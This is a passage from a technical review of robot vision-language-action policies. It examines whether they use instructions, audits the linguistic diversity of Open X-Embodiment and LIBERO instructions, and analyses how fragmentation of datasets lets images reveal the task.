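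The gain itself is less certain. Each figure comes from 5,000 trials, so chance variation between trials is unlikely to explain it, but Chen, Yang and colleagues trained with a single random seed, and two training runs of the same policy may well differ by a few points.

Lian and colleagues got a similar result on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, with a humanoid robot that moves objects between containers and surfaces. Their vision-only policy succeeded in 44.6% of trials, and the policy with instructions in 47.8%. They attribute the small gap to training data with many different-looking scenes but few tasks. In one example, the robot puts a can in a drawer and closes the drawer without any instruction.

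This comparison is weaker evidence than the one on LIBERO. The policy with instructions failed more than half the time, and many of those failures probably came from poor grasping or placing, which hides whatever the instruction contributes. The 47.8% also comes from the developers of the software that Lian and colleagues used, so the two figures belong to separate projects. And the average conceals large differences between tasks, each of which had 50 trials:

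| RoboCasa task | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle into a cabinet, then close it | 46% | 70% |
| Can into a drawer, then close it | 80% | 78% |
| Object from a cutting board to a tiered basket | 56% | 20% |
| Object from a plate to a bowl | 60% | 26% |

Chance could easily explain differences of ten points at this sample size, but the last two rows show drops of 36 and 34 points. The images were apparently enough for some RoboCasa tasks but not for others.

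### Recordings of real robots

In their third experiment, Lian and colleagues trained policies on real-robot demonstrations, combining BridgeData V2 with the data behind RT-1, an early language-conditioned policy from Google. They tested the policies in SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates real-robot set-ups. The training loss was 0.13 without the instruction and 0.08 with it, which they call comparable, but the vision-only policy had a success rate near zero in SimplerEnv. They conclude that images allow shortcuts even in varied real-world data, and that these shortcuts fail in new surroundings.

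The losses don't support the first half of this conclusion. 0.13 is more than 60% higher than 0.08. The loss here is a squared error, and for squared errors there is an exact relation between the best prediction with the instruction, g(v,ℓ), and the best prediction without it, f(v). If u is the value to be predicted, then

E‖u − f(v)‖² = E‖u − g(v,ℓ)‖² + E‖g(v,ℓ) − f(v)‖².

The last term is the average squared change that the instruction makes to the prediction. If both networks had reached the best possible predictions, this term would be 0.13 − 0.08 = 0.05, and the instruction would be far from redundant. The loss is an average over all frames, so if the instruction mattered in only a fifth of them, the gap in those frames would be 0.25, about three times the overall loss of the policy that had the instruction.

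Real networks don't make the best possible predictions, so the gap doesn't prove that the instruction matters either. A sentence an annotator wrote for one recording may help the network recognise that recording and reproduce it from memory. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that training loss was generally a poor guide to success. On LIBERO, CoRP had a higher training loss with language than without it, but it succeeded far more often with language.

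The vision-only policy may have failed in SimplerEnv because it lacked the instruction, because the images were unlike those it had trained on, or both. The changed images cannot be the full explanation, since the policy with instructions saw them too and averaged 55.2% on the same four tasks. The missing instruction probably isn't the full explanation either. One of the tasks is to put a carrot on a plate, and a scene with little besides a carrot and a plate leaves few sensible things to do. On LIBERO Goal, which has ten tasks, a policy without instructions still picked the right one about a tenth of the time. The near-zero success rate in SimplerEnv suggests that the vision-only policy did not complete any recognisable task, perhaps because the backgrounds and lighting it had relied on were gone. Testing both policies in scenes like those in the training data as well would have separated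 the two causes. Without that test, LIBERO provides much stronger evidence than SimplerEnv.

### The image gives away the task as the robot moves

Even on Goal, the task is uncertain mainly at the start. *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested when the image begins to reveal the task, using two runs that began from the same arrangement and diverged because the robot had received different instructions. A linear classifier trained only on the policy's visual features could not tell the runs apart before the robot grasped anything, but could once the robot had grasped or moved an object.

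In a second test, on LIBERO Object, a linear classifier identified which of the ten tasks was under way with 95.8% accuracy from single images taken at different moments by two cameras. The test used only about 100 evaluation images, and the high accuracy is unsurprising because each task in the suite has its own scene. The comparison of the two runs is more informative about Goal because it held the scene fixed, but it covers only one scene.

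However, the instruction can become essential again later in a run. In at least three Goal tasks, the robot picks up the bowl first, then puts it on the plate, on the stove or on top of the cabinet. Once the robot is holding the bowl, the wine bottle is ruled out, but about 1.6 bits of uncertainty remain if the three destinations are equally common. Chen, Tian and colleagues observed something similar when they estimated how strongly the instruction affected a policy's actions during a run with the wine bottle. The effect was strongest near decision points, such as handling or placing an object, and weakest during the long movements between them.

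They also tested three VLA policies by changing the instruction partway through a Goal task. Each policy succeeded more than 90% of the time on single tasks. After the change, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 25% of trials, MolmoAct in 30% and π0.5, the successor to π0, in 40%. The policies often carried on with the original task.

Not all of these failures mean that the policy ignored the new instruction. A robot that is already holding the bottle may be unable to put it down and turn on the stove, since no demonstration starts from there. In either case, the data lacks the relevant examples, because every demonstration keeps one instruction from beginning to end and none pairs a half-finished task with a request for a different one. When Chen, Tian and colleagues generated such transitions and trained π0.5 on them and on its own successful switches, the success rate after a change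 of instruction rose by about ten points. Training on ten tasks per scene therefore encourages a policy to use the instruction when a run begins, but does much less to make it keep checking the instruction.

### Asking for a different object in a familiar scene

The vision-only experiments don't show how a policy trained with instructions behaves on the suites where it didn't need the instructions. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this on LIBERO Object in *Encoded but Not in Control*. Each of the suite's ten scenes contains six objects that the robot could pick up, but the demonstrations in that scene always involve the same one. The researchers left the scene unchanged and asked for one of the other five objects, all of which were visible, within reach and included in the training data.

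The tests covered two VLA policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the scene will change.

| Policy | Went for the original object | Went for the requested object | Completed the requested task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 86.5% | 13.0% | 11.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| FastWAM | 98.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 96.3% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

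With the usual instructions, all four policies succeed in at least 98% of trials on this suite. When given an unfamiliar request, they still picked up the original object and put it in the basket in most trials, so they weren't simply confused. On a real robot in six scenes, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 also went for the original object, in 81% and 94% of trials. Two earlier benchmarks, LIBERO-CF and LangGap, had shown the same failure using instructions for other feasible tasks in fixed scenes.

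Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows that these policies don't ignore language. They replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence and counted how often the policies still completed the original task. On Goal, success fell from at least 97% to between 4% and 12%, about the level of a policy without instructions. On Object, it fell to between 49% and 87%. The vision-only policy of Lian and colleagues scored 99.6% on that suite, so the policies given an irrelevant sentence did worse than one given none. These are different policies, and only the vision-only one was trained without instructions. Still, the wording of the instruction evidently affected how well the policies worked on Object, even though they didn't need it to choose the object.

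Replacing only the object names with random nouns had a much smaller effect. The four policies still completed 83% to 97% of the Object tasks and 49% to 82% of the Goal tasks, where 10% is possible without any instruction. This is probably because the remaining words still distinguish many of the ten Goal instructions. "Turn on" occurs with the stove and "push" with the plate, so a policy can often identify the task without reading the noun. If so, a policy trained on Goal learns to tell ten fixed sentences apart without fully understanding what they refer to, and the narrow wording matters even with ten tasks in the scene.

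Jiang and colleagues also used a linear classifier to identify the requested object from the internal features that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 compute for the instruction. It did so almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning. This finding is modest on its own, because features computed from a sentence that names an object can be expected to contain that name. But it shows that information about the new request was available while the policies reached for the old object, and their behaviour shows that this information rarely determined which object the robot picked up.

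Before fine-tuning, these features in π0.5 grouped by requested object. Afterwards, those in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene, although the object remained identifiable. A statistical decomposition of the features showed the same shift in both networks, with the scene accounting for more of the variation and the object for less. This is what one would expect if training on scenes with a single task taught the networks to organise their features around the scene. However, Jiang and colleagues caution that they have not shown that this change causes the robot to pick up the wrong object.

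## Open X-Embodiment's instructions: how few words and sentences they use

Open X-Embodiment (OXE) is a public collection of real-robot recordings and one of the main sources of training data for VLA policies. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) describes how 21 institutions assembled it from 60 existing datasets recorded by 34 laboratories. The collection contains more than a million episodes from 22 types of robot, including single arms, two-armed robots and four-legged ones. The collaboration converted the recordings to one file format and trained policies on some of them, with camera images and a written instruction as input.

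Most of the laboratories did not record their data for such policies, so the instructions differ. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) report in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* that over 40 of the datasets have language annotations. O'Neill and colleagues used a language model to extract the objects and actions named in the instructions. Most of the skills were forms of picking and placing, with a long tail of rarer ones such as wiping and assembling.

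O'Neill and colleagues also give a total of 160,266 tasks. If this is a count of distinct instructions, it is a poor measure of how many different things the robots do. Language Table, a dataset in which a robot pushes blocks around a table, has 127,370 distinct sentences and could account for almost four fifths of the total.

### How the audit measured variety

Wanna and colleagues audited the instructions of four OXE datasets: Language Table, RT-1 (a mobile robot in kitchens), BRIDGE (a small arm in toy kitchens) and TacoPlay (unscripted play with blocks, drawers and cabinets). They also audited LIBERO, which is not part of OXE. For comparison, they included ALFRED, a simulated household benchmark with step-by-step instructions, and several collections used to train language models to follow requests, such as OASST2, whose requests were written by people.

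| Dataset | Distinct sentences | Distinct words | Compression ratio | Embedding dimensions | Similarity of sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 577 | 49 | 118.20 | 33 | 5.09% |
| BRIDGE | 11,693 | 1,189 | 64.90 | 125 | 3.68% |
| TacoPlay | 403 | 74 | 158.86 | 42 | 8.86% |
| Language Table | 127,370 | 928 | 56.64 | 86 | 9.19% |
| LIBERO | 112 | 79 | 134.86 | 34 | 12.22% |
| ALFRED | 126,005 | 2,627 | 5.91 | 159 | 5.71% |
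| OASST2 | 39,301 | 35,445 | 2.75 | 254 | 2.25% |

Higher numbers mean more variety in the columns for sentences, words and embedding dimensions, and less variety in the other two.

Wanna and colleagues count each distinct wording as one unique sentence, however often it occurs. The total therefore depends on both the number of tasks and the number of ways each task is worded. With 17 objects, for example, the pattern "move [object] near [object]" produces 17 × 16 = 272 unique sentences, each naming a different task.

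RT-1's instructions use 49 distinct words, including six verbs: pick, place, move, open, close and knock. The rest are mostly names of objects, colours and positions. BRIDGE has the largest vocabulary of the five robot datasets, partly because its annotators used different names for the same thing. An eggplant, for example, is also called a "brinjal" or a "brezzela". The researchers split the text at spaces and did not group related forms, so "mango" and "mangoes" count as two words, and a misspelling counts as a separate word.

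The **compression ratio** is the size of the text divided by its size after compression with gzip, a standard program that replaces repeated passages with short references to earlier ones. Repetitive text shrinks more, so its ratio is higher.

**Embedding dimensions.** The sentence encoder used for the table is a network that turns each sentence into 512 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. Principal component analysis then finds the directions, or dimensions, in which a dataset's sentences differ most. The table gives the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance. In these datasets, that number follows vocabulary size more closely than the number of distinct sentences. Language Table has eleven times as many sentences as BRIDGE but needs only 86 dimensions, compared with 125 for BRIDGE, presumably because nearly all of its sentences are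 about moving a few blocks.

Wanna and colleagues measured how similar the instructions are in sentence structure. A parser breaks each sentence into a tree of nested phrases, and the measure compares two trees by the fragments they share. They averaged it over pairs drawn from 1,000 sampled instructions. They also counted sequences of parts of speech. The most common sequence in TacoPlay, the one in "put the purple block on the table", accounts for 24% of the dataset's distinct sentences. In RT-1, the most common sequence accounts for 11%.

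Wanna and colleagues listed the verbs that occur with each object and found fewer than ten for most objects. ALFRED and Language Table have a more even spread, while RT-1 has conspicuous gaps. For example, its robot often picks up bananas but never moves them near anything. Some limits come from what a robot can physically do, but others look avoidable. The researchers point out that TacoPlay's stacked blocks could also be tipped over.

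Negations and conditions are also rare in the instructions. RT-1, TacoPlay and LIBERO have no negations ("the apple that is not rotten") or conditions ("if the drawer is open"), and BRIDGE has 27 negations and two conditions among its thousands of sentences. Instructions with several steps are much more common.

### Where the measures disagree

Wanna and colleagues conclude that the robot datasets have the least variety in words, meaning and structure. The vocabulary and embedding figures support this, but the comparisons between pairs of sentences are less clear. BRIDGE's sentences vary more in structure than ALFRED's, and about as much as those in Alpaca, a set of requests written by a language model. RT-1's sentences also vary slightly more in structure than ALFRED's, although they use only 49 different words.

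The same thing happens with ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both sentences, even with other words in between, and compares its length with the lengths of the sentences. BRIDGE's "put the spoon on the cloth" and "put the mangoes in a pan" share "put the", two words out of six, for a score of 0.33. RT-1's "place 7up can into middle drawer" and "move coke can near water bottle" share only "can", for a score of 0.17. A lower score means more varied instructions, and the average is 0.19 for RT-1 and 0.21 for ALFRED.

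Part of the explanation is probably that RT-1's vocabulary lacks "the" and "a", which most English sentences share. Pairwise scores also don't reflect the total number of different sentences, so a dataset with ten completely dissimilar instructions would score very well.

How diverse Language Table's instructions appear depends on the measure. Wanna and colleagues describe the dataset as the upper limit of linguistic diversity among the robot datasets because no single sequence of word types dominates. By average structural similarity, however, it is the second most uniform of the five, after LIBERO.

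### Are fewer than 2% of the instructions unique?

The audit found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in each of the five datasets are unique: 0.02% in RT-1, 0.2% in TacoPlay, 1.4% in BRIDGE, 1.72% in LIBERO and 1.81% in Language Table. In ALFRED, 79.9% are unique. Wanna and colleagues attribute the low figures largely to repeated trials, in which a robot carries out the same command many times.

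The totals behind these percentages are too large for that to be the main reason. The audit reports more than 3.7 million sentences for RT-1, but the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists only 87,212 episodes. Those episodes contain 3,786,400 time steps, which matches the audit's total. Similarly, the audit reports 7.0 million sentences for Language Table, which has 442,226 episodes and 7,045,476 time steps. OXE's file format repeats the instruction at every step, so the audit evidently counted each copy.

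The other two OXE datasets fit this explanation, though less exactly. TacoPlay has 237,798 time steps in 3,603 episodes. The audit's total of 214,000 sentences is 90% of the time steps, as expected if the audit left out a test portion. For BRIDGE, TensorFlow lists 25,460 training episodes and 3,475 test episodes. A total of 864,000 sentences would mean 34 steps per training episode, close to the average of 37 in the later version of the dataset.

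The LIBERO figure, by contrast, is already a share of episodes, because its total of 6,500 equals 50 demonstrations for each of the full benchmark's 130 tasks. Those tasks include 90 outside the four suites discussed earlier.

Dividing the number of distinct sentences by the number of episodes gives a very different picture:

| Dataset | Published share | Highest share possible per time step | Share per episode | Episodes per distinct sentence |
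|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 0.02% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 151 |
| BRIDGE | 1.4% | 2.9% | 46% | 2.2 |
| TacoPlay | 0.2% | 1.5% | 11% | 9 |
| Language Table | 1.81% | 6.3% | 29% | 3.5 |
| LIBERO | 1.72% | not applicable | 1.7% | 58 |

The third column shows what the published share would have been if every episode had a unique sentence. Even then, it would have been at most 1.5% for TacoPlay and slightly over 2% for RT-1.

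The recalculated shares are approximate. If the audit also included BRIDGE's test episodes, BRIDGE's share falls to 40%. BRIDGE also records whether each episode has an instruction, and excluding any episodes without one would raise the share. The share could also be too high, because Wanna and colleagues mention removing punctuation but not converting capitals, so "Put the pot down" and "put the pot down" may count as two sentences. None of these adjustments could bring BRIDGE's share close to 2%.

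As a claim about how often people reused an instruction, the headline therefore holds for RT-1 and LIBERO but not for the other three datasets. BRIDGE's 46% is even slightly above the audit's 39.4% for SCOUT, a collection of spoken dialogue between people and robots. The published figures are still correct as counts of training records. Each record is one time step, so a policy is trained on the same sentence dozens of times per episode, even in a dataset where annotators worded every instruction differently.

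Even the share per episode is a poor way to rank datasets of different sizes, because the more sentences people write about a limited set of objects, the more often they repeat one by chance. Language Table has a lower share than BRIDGE but nearly eleven times as many distinct sentences.

Repeated copies probably also inflate the compression ratios. If every line of a text occurs 40 times in a row, the uncompressed file is 40 times as large, while the compressed file grows much less. The ratios of 57 to 159 for the OXE datasets therefore depend partly on how many steps an episode has, and comparing them with ALFRED's 5.91 is not informative. Dividing each ratio by the number of steps would overcorrect, because the copies still take up some space in the compressed file.

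Repeated copies of a sentence affect the other measures less. They don't change the number of distinct words or sentences. They also wouldn't change the embedding dimensions if every sentence were repeated equally often, but in practice longer episodes get more weight. The pairwise measures should change little, because two sentences drawn at random from thousands of episodes will seldom come from the same episode. RT-1, TacoPlay and LIBERO still have very small vocabularies and few sentences, and all five datasets have fewer distinct words and embedding dimensions than ALFRED.

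The BRIDGE figures also come from an older dataset than the one most researchers now use. Wanna and colleagues audited the original release available through OXE. BridgeData V2, which Walke, Black and colleagues introduced, has 60,096 episodes, about twice as many as the original, from 24 environments.

### What the wording leaves open

Wanna and colleagues say they analysed only text, not how it relates to the images or the robot's movements. A list of instructions doesn't show which scene each one belongs to. For example, one dataset could have 100 demonstrations of "pick up the cup" from one kitchen and 100 of "pick up the spoon" from another. A second could have the same 200 instructions, but with both objects on the table in both kitchens and each task recorded equally often in each kitchen. Every measure in the audit would be identical, yet the scene entropy would be zero in the first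 dataset and 1 bit in the second. LIBERO's Goal and Object suites differ in a similar way, since their instructions are similarly repetitive but only Goal has several tasks per scene.

The number of verbs per object comes closest to measuring scene–task coupling. If every instruction about a banana begins with "pick", the verb adds no information once a policy has identified the banana as the relevant object. Wanna and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on such data may eventually learn to ignore the command, citing work by Shah and colleagues on simplicity bias, but they did not train policies to test this. The measure also doesn't account for the other objects in view. In a scene with a banana, a can and a sponge, the robot still has to choose which object to act on, even if each has only one verb.

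One remedy they propose is to have language models paraphrase existing instructions, replace words with synonyms and vary the sentence structure. Another is to encourage operators to record more varied combinations of verbs and objects. Only the second adds tasks, and the new combinations make the instruction more informative if operators record them in scenes that already appear with other tasks.

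### Richer wording in newer datasets

A count of distinct words gives a verb that occurs once the same weight as one that occurs in half of all instructions. Entropy avoids this because it depends on how often each word occurs. If a dataset uses four verbs equally often, the entropy of the verb is 2 bits, but if one verb accounts for 97% of the instructions and the other three for 1% each, it is only 0.24 bits. Separate counts for nouns, verbs and adjectives also show whether the instructions vary in their objects, their actions or the descriptions that distinguish one object from another.

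Such counts are useful for judging data from outside robotics. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos*, turned videos of everyday activities, mostly from head-mounted cameras, into about a million short episodes. They split the videos at points where the hands slowed down, then gave GPT-4.1 eight frames from each clip, with the hand's path drawn on them, and asked it to describe the action as a command. They argue that the resulting dataset covers far more objects, skills and settings than existing robot data. Because a language model wrote the commands after the fact, the frequencies of their verbs and adjectives reflect the model's usual phrasing as well as what people did in the videos.

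*FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, September 2026) released 40,543 recordings of a two-armed robot, with an instruction for each step of a task, or about 13 per recording. A separate team of annotators wrote the instructions in free text after the recordings were made. *FineART* compares them with the instructions in ABC-130K, another recent two-arm dataset with step-by-step instructions for a similar number of hours.

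| | FineART | ABC-130K |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct step labels | 110,299 | 7,977 |
| Distinct expressions for objects | 23,589 | 534 |
| Mentions of an object that include its colour | 81.1% | under 0.01% |
| Mentions that include its position | 14.8% | 0.80% |
| Cases with two objects of the same kind where the label distinguishes them | 81.4% | 44.0% |

About a fifth of FineART's 533,913 step labels are distinct. This total counts each label once, rather than once per time step. Some of the difference from ABC-130K comes from how the annotators divided the recordings. The median step lasts 8.6 seconds in FineART and 3.5 seconds in ABC-130K, and a longer step gives an annotator more to describe. Choghari and colleagues also note that the object figures reflect how specifically annotators name things as well as what the robots handled.

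Unlike synonyms, the distinguishing descriptions can make an instruction necessary. If there are two cups on the table, "pick up the red cup" specifies which one to pick up, but "pick up the cup" doesn't. In one test of spatial instructions, a policy trained on the step labels succeeded in 100% of trials, compared with 32% for a matched policy without this training. The two policies differed in how many labels they received and in whether they learned to predict the next step, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of more varied or more precise wording.

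FineART's objects may still reveal the overall task, because each set of objects appears with only one task. The researchers assigned a unique set to each pair of task and operator and changed it every five episodes, which prevents a policy from relying on one familiar cup or towel.

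## Open X-Embodiment's images: separate collections that reveal the task

In the simulator SimplerEnv, Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on OXE. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a coke can instead. The spoon task comes from the Bridge recordings, while only the RT-1 recordings contain the coke can task. The policies had apparently learned to perform RT-1 tasks in scenes resembling RT-1, whatever the instruction.

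Xing and colleagues trace the failure to how OXE was assembled. Each laboratory recorded its own tasks in its own rooms and from its own camera positions, so a single image can reveal which collection it belongs to and therefore which tasks are likely. The researchers use the term "fragmentation" for this division into parts with little in common.

### How varied and how separate the collections are

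Xing and colleagues examined 27 OXE sub-datasets that several VLA developers had used for training. They took the first image of each episode, since later ones change little, and ran it through two pretrained image networks. The combined output is a list of numbers, which they scaled so that every image becomes a point on a sphere, with similar images close together. They define the diversity of a sub-dataset as

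diversity = 1 / E[exp(−t‖x − y‖²)],

where x and y are two images drawn at random from it and t sets how close two images must be to count as similar.

The score is roughly a count of distinct images. A sub-dataset of identical images scores 1, and one split evenly into ten groups of identical images scores about 10 if the groups look very different from each other. The second measure, disparity, applies the same formula to pairs of images from different sub-datasets. It is high when images in one sub-dataset rarely have a close match in another.

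Xing and colleagues compared the OXE sub-datasets with ten large collections of photographs, some with captions, such as ImageNet and COCO. Every OXE sub-dataset had much less diverse images and instructions. Even DROID, a newer robot dataset whose builders aimed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower. The formula is exponential, so a small difference in distance can produce a large gap in scores. At the setting they used, t = 20, a difference of 0.35 in the typical squared distance, on a scale from 0 to 4, can change the score a thousandfold.

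The result for disparity depends on t. If only very close matches count as similar, OXE's sub-datasets are further apart from one another than the photograph collections are, but under a looser standard they are closer together. Xing and colleagues explain that nearly all robot recordings show indoor tabletops, so no two are extremely different, but two laboratories rarely produce nearly identical images. On a two-dimensional map of the image features, the photograph collections overlap, while the robot sub-datasets form separate clusters.

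The tasks hardly overlap either. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset, and only 3.7% of the pairs of sub-datasets share any task. Most sub-datasets have fewer than ten tasks. These counts appear to treat every distinct instruction as a task. If so, "pick up the can" and "pick can" count as two tasks, and the real overlap is larger. Measured by text features, instructions from different OXE sub-datasets are more alike than texts from different photograph collections, because many laboratories recorded picking, placing, opening and closing.

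### Two collections with nothing in common

To show how fragmentation ties scenes to tasks, Xing and colleagues analyse two equally large collections. Let T be the task and S the camera viewpoint and background. They measure the correlation between them with normalised mutual information,

Ī(S;T) = 2 I(S;T) / (H(S) + H(T)),

which is 0 when S and T are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

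Suppose that the collections share no tasks and no viewpoints. Identifying the task of a randomly chosen demonstration then takes 1 bit to say which collection it comes from, plus the average uncertainty within the two collections:

H(T) = 1 + [H(T₁) + H(T₂)]/2.

The same holds for S. Xing and colleagues also assume that scene and task are independent within each collection. The viewpoint then reveals the collection, which is worth 1 bit, and nothing about which of the collection's tasks is under way, so I(S;T) = 1. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the collections, H(T₁) + H(T₂) + H(S₁) + H(S₂), substitution gives their first proposition:

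Ī(S;T) = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4).

If each collection has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the correlation is perfect. If each collection instead has four equally likely tasks and four equally likely viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the correlation falls to 1/3. Xing and colleagues conclude that more diversity within collections weakens the shortcut.

The unnormalised information, however, is 1 bit in both cases. Diversity makes that bit a smaller share of the total uncertainty, but the image still rules out every task from the other collection. This happens in the spoon test, where the instruction came from one collection and the scene apparently from the other. For m equally large collections with nothing in common, the image would reveal log₂ m bits, or about 4.75 bits for 27 collections. The figure is lower for OXE because its sub-datasets differ greatly in size.

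The normalised measure also hides what kind of diversity a collection has:

| Each of the two collections contains | C | Normalised information | Information about the task from the scene | Scene entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, one viewpoint | 0 | 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Four tasks, four viewpoints, in all combinations | 8 | 1/3 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| One task, sixteen viewpoints | 8 | 1/3 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

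In the second row, a policy needs the instruction to choose among four tasks. In the third, the image completely determines the task, so a vision-only policy could succeed every time. The formula gives both rows the same value. More viewpoints may still help a network handle unfamiliar camera positions, but they don't require it to use the instruction.

### What overlap can do

The second proposition covers collections that share some tasks or viewpoints. Xing and colleagues measure the overlap, here called K, by adding up the shares of each collection's demonstrations that involve a shared task and the shares that involve a shared viewpoint. K runs from 0 to 4, and they derive the bound

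Ī(S;T) ≤ (4 − K) / (C + 4 − K).

At full overlap the bound is zero, so the image should carry no information about the task.

The bound fails when the collections use the shared tasks and viewpoints at different rates. Suppose two laboratories both record opening a drawer and lifting a cup, each from a left and a right camera. In the first, 90% of demonstrations show the drawer task and 90% come from the left camera. In the second, both figures are 10%. Task and camera are independent within each laboratory. K is 4, yet an image from the left camera belongs to a drawer demonstration 82% of the time, and I(S;T) is 0.32 bits. The proof sets the terms for shared values to zero, which is correct only if those values are equally common in both collections.

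If scene and task are independent within each laboratory, they remain independent in the pooled data as long as either the scenes or the tasks occur in the same proportions at every laboratory. In that case, if every laboratory recorded the same tasks in the same proportions, an image would reveal the laboratory but nothing about the task, no matter how different the rooms looked.

Xing and colleagues also suggest why policies follow the image rather than the instruction when both identify the same sub-dataset. In OXE, images from different sub-datasets are further apart than instructions are, and in the linear model described earlier, training favours the input with the larger differences. The measured distances are only weak evidence for this, because they come from separate image and text networks with no common scale, and a VLA policy learns its own features.

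### Tasks and scenes that change together

An important assumption is that scene and task are independent within each sub-dataset. Xing and colleagues consider it approximately valid because laboratories record under controlled conditions, but their own examples from OXE show that it often fails. CMU Stretch consists of separate scenes, each with its own task. In Berkeley AutoLab UR5, people moving in the background changed the view over time, and the robot's tasks changed over the same period. Only Language Table fits the assumption well, because little besides the lighting varies and the lighting is unrelated to the task.

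If scene and task are linked within the collections, the total information becomes

I(S;T) = 1 + [I(S₁;T₁) + I(S₂;T₂)]/2.

If each task in the earlier collections with four tasks and four viewpoints has its own viewpoint instead, the total rises from 1 bit to 3, the normalised value rises from 1/3 to 1, and the scene entropy falls from 2 bits to zero. Adding viewpoints this way has the opposite effect of what the first proposition predicts. This case is closer to reality where an operator repeats one task in a fixed scene, as Lian and colleagues describe.

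Xing and colleagues confirmed the effect with MiniVLA, a VLA policy with fewer than a billion parameters. They gave each task its own viewpoint, which raised the number of viewpoints in the training data from two to ten. The policy's success rate on unfamiliar pairings of viewpoint and task dropped to zero, although the test used the same positions and viewpoints as before.

### Moving the camera in LIBERO

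Xing and colleagues tested the theory on LIBERO's Spatial suite, whose tasks differ only in where the bowl starts. They built two training collections, each with its own range of camera angles and its own bowl positions. At test time they swapped the angles, so a policy that relied on the viewpoint would reach for the wrong place. For each task, they rendered LIBERO's 50 recordings from four random angles each, which gave 200 demonstrations.

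The researchers tested MiniVLA, π0 and Diffusion Policy, which receives images but no instruction. They recorded the success rate and a shortcut score. For the shortcut score, human judges watched every trial and gave 1 if the robot clearly carried out the task associated with the viewpoint, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it attempted the requested task.

When each collection covered a narrow range of viewing angles and the two ranges were far apart, all three policies relied entirely on the viewpoint and none succeeded on the swapped pairs. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together raised the success rate above zero. The shortcut score fell first, and successes appeared only with further changes to the data. Using more bowl positions per collection also helped, except with Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues suspect that without an instruction this policy could not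 identify which visual features mattered.

The experiment doesn't fully separate diversity from distance, because widening the ranges of angles around fixed centres also narrows the gap between the ranges. The researchers also chose the angles to capture the point where behaviour changes, so the results show that the transition exists but not how often ordinary datasets fall on the wrong side of it.

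The experiment also provides little evidence about whether policies use instructions. The original Spatial scenes contain two bowls, and the researchers removed one so that Diffusion Policy could do the tasks. The remaining bowl is visible, so a policy can reach it on the swapped pairs without using the instruction. Diffusion Policy did so once its training viewpoints were varied enough. The experiment does show that a policy may follow the camera angle even when the target is visible.

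### A third object as a bridge

The real-robot experiment with the two bags, described earlier, does put the viewpoint in conflict with the instruction. Xing and colleagues then tried two remedies in a similar set-up. In one, they added demonstrations of a third task, putting paper in a basket, recorded from both cameras. In the other, they used ZeroNVS, a network that generates new views of a scene, to turn each left-camera image into an approximate right-camera image and vice versa.

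| Training data for π0 | Shortcut score | Success on swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| The same, plus generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object worked better even though it left the original correlation in place. Each bag was still the target from only one camera, so the camera still ruled out one of the two bags, but it alone no longer determined the task. If the paper task made up half of the recordings from each camera and the same objects were in view throughout, the scene entropy rose from 0 to 1 bit. The policy then had to use the instruction to do well in training, and it generalized to pairings absent from the training data.

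This is encouraging for data collection, because recording a few shared tasks takes much less work than recording every task from every viewpoint. But the evidence is limited. With ten trials per condition, the first two success rates probably correspond to 4 and 15 successes out of 20. Adding the third object also added training data, and a control group with extra recordings of the two bags would have shown how much the additional data contributed.

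### Editing the images of existing recordings

Recording new demonstrations is expensive, so Xing and colleagues also tried swapping objects between existing images. Their software cuts the target object out of an image, fills in the background and pastes an object from another scene in its place. It then puts the original object back elsewhere as a distractor. The edited scene contains two possible targets, so the instruction now helps identify the right one.

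On the real robot, the researchers recorded twenty demonstrations of putting a banana on a plate, seen from the left camera with a yellow tablecloth, and twenty with a watermelon, seen from the right camera without the tablecloth. Each demonstration included only one of the two objects. At test time both were present, and the researchers asked for the one that had not appeared in that scene's demonstrations. The shortcut score was 0.8 for π0 after ordinary fine-tuning and about a quarter after fine-tuning on edited images. In SimplerEnv, the researchers fine-tuned π0 on 242 successful runs in simulated Bridge and RT-1 scenes. The policy trained without edited images had a shortcut score of 1.0, the maximum, and training with edited images lowered it.

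For object swapping, Xing and colleagues measured only whether the robot went for the right object, because their editing was too crude to test success fairly. The method also reuses the original movements, so it needs objects that the robot can grasp in much the same way. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) warns that carelessly mixing generated images with real ones can corrupt what a policy learns.

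Xing and colleagues didn't try their remedies on the whole of OXE. *OXE-AugE* edits images on that scale, but it changes the robot. It adds versions of the recordings with nine different robot bodies, bringing the total to more than 4.4 million trajectories, over three times the original size. Fine-tuning on this dataset improved the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 by 24% to 45% on combinations of robot and gripper they had not seen. A policy trained on it can't identify the laboratory as easily from the robot arm, but it can still do so from the table, the background and the camera position.

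### Models that differ on the same data

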